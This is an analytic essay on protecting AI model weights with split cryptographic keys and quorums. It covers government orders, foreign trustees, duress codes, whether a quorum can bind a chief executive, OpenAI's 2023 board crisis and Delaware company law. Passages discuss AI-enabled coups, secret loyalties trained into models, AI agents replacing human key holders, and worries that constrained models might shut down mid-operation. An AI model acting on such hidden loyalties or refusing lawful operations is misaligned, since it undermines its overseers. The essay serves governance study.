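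The courts have not settled which description fits. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one supply-chain designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, and blocked the government-wide and contractor bans. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law, and rejected the retaliation claim. The majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during military operations (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

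Judges disagreed about two closely related decisions even after months of written argument. Key holders with a Friday deadline are unlikely to do better, so it seems unwise to give them the final say on whether an order is lawful. They can more reasonably insist on a written order and enough time for the company to challenge it. Courts can sometimes grant a restraining order within days, so even a short waiting period would help.

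A split key also makes an order to keep a model locked easier to obey than an order to hand over the weights. Key holders can keep the model locked by doing nothing, although somebody still has to switch off any running copies. Handing over the weights requires a quorum to act. A quorum can therefore delay a government that wants the model for itself without getting in the way of one that wants to stop a dangerous release.

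The foreign trustee is hardest to defend once the courts have upheld an order. If the trustee still refuses, an unelected private person is overruling the country's laws. People who distrust that government may want this, but others will see it as a company placing itself beyond the law.

### Independence in numbers

Blockchain projects have tried to specify how independent a group of key holders must be. A rollup is a blockchain that processes transactions separately and posts the results to Ethereum, a larger blockchain. Many rollups have a security council, whose members can jointly change the rollup's software in an emergency. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*, a rating system for rollups, requires a council to have at least eight participants and 75% of them to agree, which is six members on a council of eight.

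At least 26% of the members must also be independent of the rollup's core team, according to Bankless, a cryptocurrency news site. Insiders then make up at most 74% of the council, so they can't reach the 75% threshold alone. A council of eight needs at least three outsiders, because with only two, the other six members could act without them. The rollup Base calls this independent blocking set a "quorum-blocking group" outside the main operator.

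L2BEAT also counts all keys belonging to one entity as a single participant. If one company employed five of eight signers, the council would have four participants, and the company would need only one other participant to reach six signatures. By this standard, the AI developer's eight officers and executives are one participant.

L2BEAT is less exact about governments. It asks for sufficiently diverse members, "possibly coming from different companies and jurisdictions", but sets no minimum number of countries. Eight unconnected companies in one country would pass a count of entities even though one state could coerce them all. If the eight members lived in four countries, two in each, it would take three states to coerce six of them. An AI developer's rule could require that no single employer or state be able to coerce a quorum, and that no single foreign state be able to coerce a blocking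 set.

Those conditions are only as reliable as the developer's knowledge of its key holders. *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations*, a proposal for the rollup Arbitrum, warns that identity checks can't establish whether a member is secretly acting for someone else. Key holders also travel, and a trustee who flies to the company's headquarters for a meeting brings their share within reach of the company's home government. RAND describes how US border officials detained a NASA employee returning from Chile and pressured the employee into letting them search a work phone.

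### The price of outside key holders

Outside trustees slow decisions. One poster in the Optimism forum's *Security Council* thread preferred a quorum of six of eight to nine of twelve, worrying that members in different time zones would be asleep or busy when a bug needed fixing. Which quorum is more likely to respond in time depends on how available its members are. If each member independently answers within an hour 90% of the time, at least six of eight will do so 96% of the time and at least nine of twelve 97%. If each answers only 70% of the time, as may happen at night, the figures are 55% and 49%.

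Adding a smaller quorum for emergencies can reduce the number of key holders an attacker must coerce. Arbitrum had two thresholds for the same twelve members, and the higher one was supposed to stop malicious upgrades that the lower one had approved. A post on the governance site Goverland pointed out that once seven of the twelve agreed to an upgrade, too few members remained to stop it, so an attacker needed only seven.

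Trustees also need to know enough about a request to judge it, so they would learn about unreleased models and new data centres. Their own governments could demand that information from them. L2BEAT requires councils to publish their members' identities or pseudonyms, which helps outsiders check that the members are independent. For model weights, a public list would also give extortionists the trustees' names. A developer could disclose the names only to an auditor, but then everybody else would have to trust the auditor. The outside representatives at the internet's root key ceremonies can work in public because the procedure they oversee is also public.

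Finally, outsiders can lock the company out because of pressure, a dispute or a lost card. L2BEAT has addressed a similar problem in rollups that let a small group pause the system in an emergency. If only the full council can end the pause, somebody could bribe a minority of its members to keep the system frozen. L2BEAT's *Stages update* therefore requires such pauses to expire. Scroll, a rollup, instead let a minority of its council end a pause, according to L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update*. A trustee can withhold a key share indefinitely, so an AI developer would need spare trustees. If each trustee is available on 90% of days, requiring two of three allows access on 97% of days.

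### Duress signals and destroyed shares

Some burglar alarms accept a duress code, which appears to switch the alarm off but secretly calls for help. A key holder's device could also accept a duress code, then secretly call for help and supply a false share. In the earlier example, the officers' half is 4, the executives' half is 3 and the key is 7. The developer could store an older, less dangerous model encrypted under the key 9. If an officer entered the duress code, the device would supply 6 instead of 4, and 6 + 3 = 9 would unlock the older model.

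This adds no delay in normal use, but somebody has to receive the alarm and know whom to send. If the threat comes from the chief executive, the alarm must go outside the company, and the recipient will then learn who holds a share. False alarms would interrupt legitimate work. Engineers who tested the decoy would probably soon notice that it was the wrong model, possibly while a key holder was still captive. An attacker who knows about duress codes may also keep threatening somebody who has already supplied the real share, because the attacker can't be sure it is real.

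Destroying shares is more drastic. An alarm would only have to erase a blocking set, such as all three copies of the officers' half, to make the encrypted file useless to anyone who hadn't already recovered the key. Servers running the model would have to erase their decrypted copies too. Without a backup, a false alarm could cost the company as much as training the model again. A rival or a saboteur could set off the alarm to cause that loss.

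Backup shares held by trustees in several other countries would make the loss temporary. Restoring access might take weeks if the trustees had to meet in person and confirm that the danger was over. Those trustees would also form another quorum, which the developer would have to include when counting sources of pressure.

Neither defence suits a lawful order. A key holder can't rely on the police for rescue when the police are enforcing the order, and anyone who responds to a court's demand by supplying a false share or destroying a real one could be prosecuted. The alarm would have to go off when soldiers break down the door but not when officers arrive with a warrant, so a person would have to decide whether to trigger it, and an attacker could threaten that person too.

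## Can a quorum bind the chief executive?

A split key can stop a chief executive from opening an encrypted model alone, but the chief executive could still choose the key holders or give orders to the engineers who run decrypted copies. How far the quorum rule binds the chief executive therefore depends largely on who is allowed to change it.

### The rule for changing the rule

Suppose a developer requires one of three security officers and two executives to open the weights, but lets any two executives appoint a new officer and issue that person a share. If all three officers refuse a request, two executives can appoint a fourth who will agree. In effect, any two executives can open the weights, even though the original rule hasn't changed.

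Any group that can change the access structure (the list of quorums) can make itself a quorum and then open the weights. The rule for changing the list must therefore be at least as strict as the rule for access, so that only a group that is already a quorum can change the list. The rule for changing this rule needs the same protection, and so on without end, unless the developer adopts one rule that also governs changes to itself.

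If a file is already encrypted and nobody kept a copy of the whole key, the mathematics can enforce this condition. In the earlier example, the key is 7, arithmetic is modulo 11, and any two of the shares 10, 2 and 5 are enough to recover the key. The first two holders could compute it as 2·10 − 2. To pass it on without revealing it, each takes one part of that sum. The first holder's part is 20, which is 9 modulo 11, and the second holder's is −2, which is also 9. Each hides their 9 in a new random line, say 9 + 4x and 9 + x, and sends the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3 to three new holders, one value to each. The new holders each add the two numbers they receive and get 1, 6 and 0, which lie on the line 7 + 5x. Any two of them can now recover the 7, which nobody had to see during the transfer.

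Neither of the old holders could have done this alone. A chief executive who can't assemble a quorum can't reissue the shares either.

### Getting round the rule without breaking it

The chief executive can still wait for vacancies and fill them with loyal people. Key holders will normally help to bring in a departed colleague's successor, because an empty post moves the company closer to a lockout. Suppose the chief executive holds one of the five executive shares and so needs one loyal officer and one other loyal executive. If each of the other seven posts has a 20% chance of becoming vacant in any year, and the chief executive fills every vacancy with somebody loyal, the chance of having both allies is 29% after one year, 61% after two and 81% after three. Dismissals would speed up the process.

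A new model gives the chief executive a quicker way around the quorum. Its weights need a new key, and whoever arranges the splitting of that key can choose a different access structure, because the old shares cannot decrypt the new file. At the pace of AI development, a chief executive who loses an argument about one model may have to wait only a few months for a better one.

The chief executive could also bypass the quorum through the engineers who run the machines, by telling one to save a copy of the weights before they are first encrypted or to use a running model for something the quorum never approved. The engineer can refuse, but may lose their job for it.

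To close these gaps, the developer would have to apply the rule to every model above a stated level of capability and put it in a document that the chief executive can't amend. Someone other than the chief executive would have to appoint enough key holders to block a quorum. Fixed terms for key holders would also help, since vacancies would then arise on a schedule rather than when the chief executive wanted one.

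### The president and the launch crews

The two-person rule doesn't bind the US president, who may consult advisers before ordering a nuclear strike but needs nobody's consent, not even the defense secretary's. The president carries codes that officers use to confirm who is giving the order. Crews further down the chain of command confirm that the order is authentic, but they have neither the time nor the information to decide whether it is wise. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but a launch crew would struggle to recognise one.

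In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major studying to be a missile launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him. The next year, during the last weeks of Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House. Schlesinger had no legal power to add himself to the chain of command, and nobody knows whom the commanders would have obeyed.

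Key holders at an AI company could easily come to work like a launch crew, believing their job is only to confirm that a request really came from the chief executive. They would then protect the weights against hackers and impostors but wouldn't restrain the chief executive. They might even increase that person's power, since nobody else could open the weights without the chief executive's approval. A developer that wants key holders to judge requests should put that in their job descriptions and accept that they will sometimes refuse.

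The usual defence of the president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch is that an enemy missile could arrive within about half an hour and that elected civilians should command the armed forces. Neither reason applies to a company that wants to copy a model to another data centre.

### What auditors assume about managers

Financial auditors assume that managers can get round any internal check. International Standard on Auditing 240, which covers fraud, treats the risk of management override as present in every company, though its level varies. Managers can tell the staff who operate a control to ignore it, so a control that works on everyone else may not work on managers. Auditors must test accounting entries, look for bias in estimates, and examine the business purpose of unusual transactions, however honest the managers seem.

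At the American telecoms company WorldCom, for example, chief financial officer Scott Sullivan had staff record billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments, which inflated profits. In 2002 the head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, began examining the entries. Sullivan asked her to postpone the audit, but she went to the board's audit committee. A rule requiring two accountants for each entry might not have stopped the fraud, because both might have obeyed Sullivan. Cooper succeeded because she could read the records and reach the directors without his permission.

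Congress responded to WorldCom and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act makes a committee of independent directors responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing a listed company's auditor, so executives no longer choose who audits them.

An auditor could test a key quorum in a similar way. They would collect every change to the list of key holders, find out who asked for it, and interview the people who had left. They would also match each decryption to an approved request and look for copies of the weights outside the quorum's control. Such an audit might deter a chief executive from months of misusing a model inside the company, but it couldn't undo a leak.

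### A joint safety board without a lock

Two formal checks at OpenAI failed when someone with more practical power wanted a different outcome. The first was a Deployment Safety Board shared with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 to review models before release. The companies agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review, and their teams documented each model's risks and tests. Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models that had been through the process.

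Yet Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance, and reportedly against OpenAI's advice, according to the New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4 and later confirmed it.

OpenAI's directors had trouble finding out what the joint board had approved. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, recounts that Altman didn't tell them about the Indian test. In the winter of 2022, he told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. Director Helen Toner discovered this after asking for the documents, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative,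 and Untrustworthy*.

Cryptography would have helped more with checking Altman's account of the approvals than with preventing Microsoft's test in India. If the joint board had signed a statement for each feature it approved, Toner could have looked for three valid signatures instead of relying on Altman. A key share held by the joint board could have stopped Microsoft from loading GPT-4 without approval. But Microsoft ran the servers, so once it had loaded the model for an approved purpose, it could have sent Indian users' queries to the same machines.

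### Five days in November 2023

The Indian test was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's non-profit board to dismiss Altman in 2023, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and chief technology officer Mira Murati had also complained about his management.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it on 17 November, announcing briefly that he had not been consistently candid with them. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back as chief executive five days after his dismissal. Three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats, and the two new directors joined after talks with him.

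Evidence from Elon Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that the directors had gained little control. Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, was keeping Altman informed during the ouster. When he texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026). The jury sided with Altman (KTVU's *Live updates*, 2026), and Musk said he would appeal, but the case was about OpenAI's turn towards profit and did not settle whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman.

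In March 2024, a law firm that OpenAI had hired to investigate concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors clearly had the formal power to remove him, but they lacked the support of the staff and Microsoft, and without that support there was little of the company left for them to govern.

If every quorum had needed a key share from OpenAI's directors, they could have kept any locked copies of its models closed. But the copies serving customers were already decrypted, and Microsoft had its own rights to the technology. Refusing to restart a failed service would also have turned customers against the directors. The share would have given them something to bargain with and perhaps a few more days to explain themselves. When they resigned, they would have had to hand it to successors whom Altman had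 helped choose.

Employees used their practical power to protect a chief executive in this case, but the same power can restrain one. If several hundred engineers refuse to carry out an order, the chief executive can't easily replace them.

### The case for binding the chief executive

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that anyone who wants to seize power has always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. That restraint may not last, because if AI systems can do those people's work, a small group or even one person might manage without them. The paper singles out the leaders of AI projects, along with heads of state, as people who might be in a position to try.

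They describe three ways this could happen. A leader could staff an organisation with AI systems openly loyal to them. Somebody could train a secret loyalty into models that others use, including governments and armies. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for planning, weapons development or hacking. Among other remedies, they want developers to adopt rules against such uses, enforce them technically, check models for hidden loyalties, and give several independent parties access to the strongest capabilities.

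A quorum is most relevant to exclusive access and secret loyalties. If retraining a model requires opening its weights, a chief executive needs at least a few accomplices to add a hidden loyalty. A quorum does much less to stop a chief executive from using a running model without safeguards. It would also fail if the company replaced its human key holders with AI agents that took orders from the chief executive.

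Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes a related recommendation to the whole industry for when AI systems can fully replace, or dramatically speed up, large teams of top researchers in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For AI research, Anthropic would consider this threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled for reasons that probably involved automation.

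At that point, a developer should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the most access can't use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy, with controls or monitoring strong enough to stop employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around it. The clause is advice for when models reach a stated level of capability, and Anthropic doesn't describe such controls as its current practice. The clause also doesn't specify which controls to use, so a developer could satisfy it without splitting a key.

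Anthropic's plan for that level includes logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by people or models. The logs could reveal an abuse by the chief executive, but only if someone independent reads them. Staff can report breaches of the policy to several recipients, and when a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy doesn't guarantee the same for reports about the chief executive, although the board receives quarterly updates on all reports.

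The AI commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company. He welcomed the rule that involves the board and the trust when marginal risk plays a major role, but he wanted their approval to be required for every substantial increase in capability. He would also have liked some of the technical staff to have a veto.

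### The case for leaving an override

The first argument against binding the chief executive is that a quorum could delay action in an emergency. If attackers break into a data centre at night, the company may have to move its weights within the hour, and two executives whose approval is needed may be unreachable on the same flight. But many emergencies call for closing access, which needs no quorum. A developer can let the chief executive, or any of several other people, stop a running model alone while still requiring a quorum to restart it. A chief executive could still abuse this power by shutting down a model to keep a regulator or the safety team from examining it.

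Accountability is a more serious objection. A chief executive answers to the board, the board answers to shareholders, and courts can hold both to their duties, but a key holder whom nobody can dismiss may answer to no one. If that person's share is mandatory, they could demand money or a change of strategy in return for unlocking a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. They could also just be wrong for years. Employees, investors and customers would suffer the consequences of a decision by somebody they couldn't remove.

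As with the foreign trustees, requiring any two of three independent key holders weakens this threat. An override also seems sensible, as long as it requires more people than ordinary access does. For example, a large majority of the board could overrule the key holders after notifying an outside auditor and waiting a week. The directors would need their own key shares, with an emergency quorum large enough that the chief executive couldn't form it by calling two friendly directors. Otherwise the arrangement wouldn't constrain the chief executive.

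### Can a board give up this control?

Even willing directors may not be free to bind their successors. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations, and section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law puts a company's business under the direction of its board unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. In *Quickturn Design Systems v. Shapiro* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court struck down a takeover defence that newly elected directors couldn't have removed for six months. The court held that the old board had no right to deprive the new one of a basic power, even temporarily.

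A contract that lets an outside trustee block every use of a company's main asset could run into the same objection. In February 2024 a Delaware judge ruled against an agreement that required the board of the investment bank Moelis & Company to get its founder's approval for many kinds of decision. The judge distinguished such internal governance arrangements from ordinary commercial contracts, which routinely restrict companies. A loan agreement, for instance, may forbid a borrower to sell its factory. A key-custody agreement has features of both kinds of agreement.

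Delaware's legislature changed the law within months. Section 122(18) now lets a company promise a current or future shareholder that it won't take certain actions without the consent of a named person or body. A trust that owned shares could therefore probably obtain a binding promise about weights. But the directors would still owe their usual duties, and a court could examine whether making or keeping the promise breached those duties.

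The rule is more secure in the charter, because directors can't amend the charter alone. Shareholders normally have to approve a change too, and the charter can require more than a simple majority. Under section 242(b)(4), if a charter requires a larger vote for some action, removing that requirement takes at least as large a vote. This is company law's version of the principle that changing a rule should be at least as hard as acting under it.

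If a contract or charter is the only safeguard, a chief executive can ignore it and open the weights, and the trustee has to go to court, probably after the damage is done. If the trustee also holds a key share needed to decrypt the weights, the company has to go to court to get it, and the weights stay encrypted in the meantime. This is true even if a judge eventually finds the written promise invalid.

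### A key held by a trust, a regulator or an auditor

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an obvious candidate for such a share. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trust held a special class of stock with the power to elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. But what Anthropic called failsafe provisions let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. A key share would make the trustees harder to ignore day to day, while shareholders could still remove them. That may be a reasonable compromise, since it takes the final decision away from the chief executive without making the trustees permanent.

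OpenAI's equivalent would be the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. If a majority of the Foundation's board could release its share, those nine could do so without the other two. The two independent directors could together block release only if it required at least ten votes. It would be simpler to give the share to those two, or to appoint more directors who aren't on the company's board.

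A regulator could refuse without risking its job, but its involvement would bring the state pressures described earlier. The US government has already acted as an outside approver without holding a key. In June 2026 Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview of GPT-5.6, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay* (2026). A chief executive can evidently accept a veto from an outsider with enough practical power. A law creating the regulator's share could also define the grounds for refusal, set a deadline for each decision and allow an appeal. Without such limits, officials could withhold their share to win concessions on unrelated matters, a danger that thezvi also raised.

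An auditor should probably not have a veto, because somebody who approves decryptions during the year can't credibly examine those approvals at the end of it. The auditor's device could instead hold a share that it releases automatically once it has recorded the request. The chief executive could still get a compliant quorum to approve an improper request, but couldn't open the locked weights without leaving a record with an auditor whom the board's independent directors had appointed.
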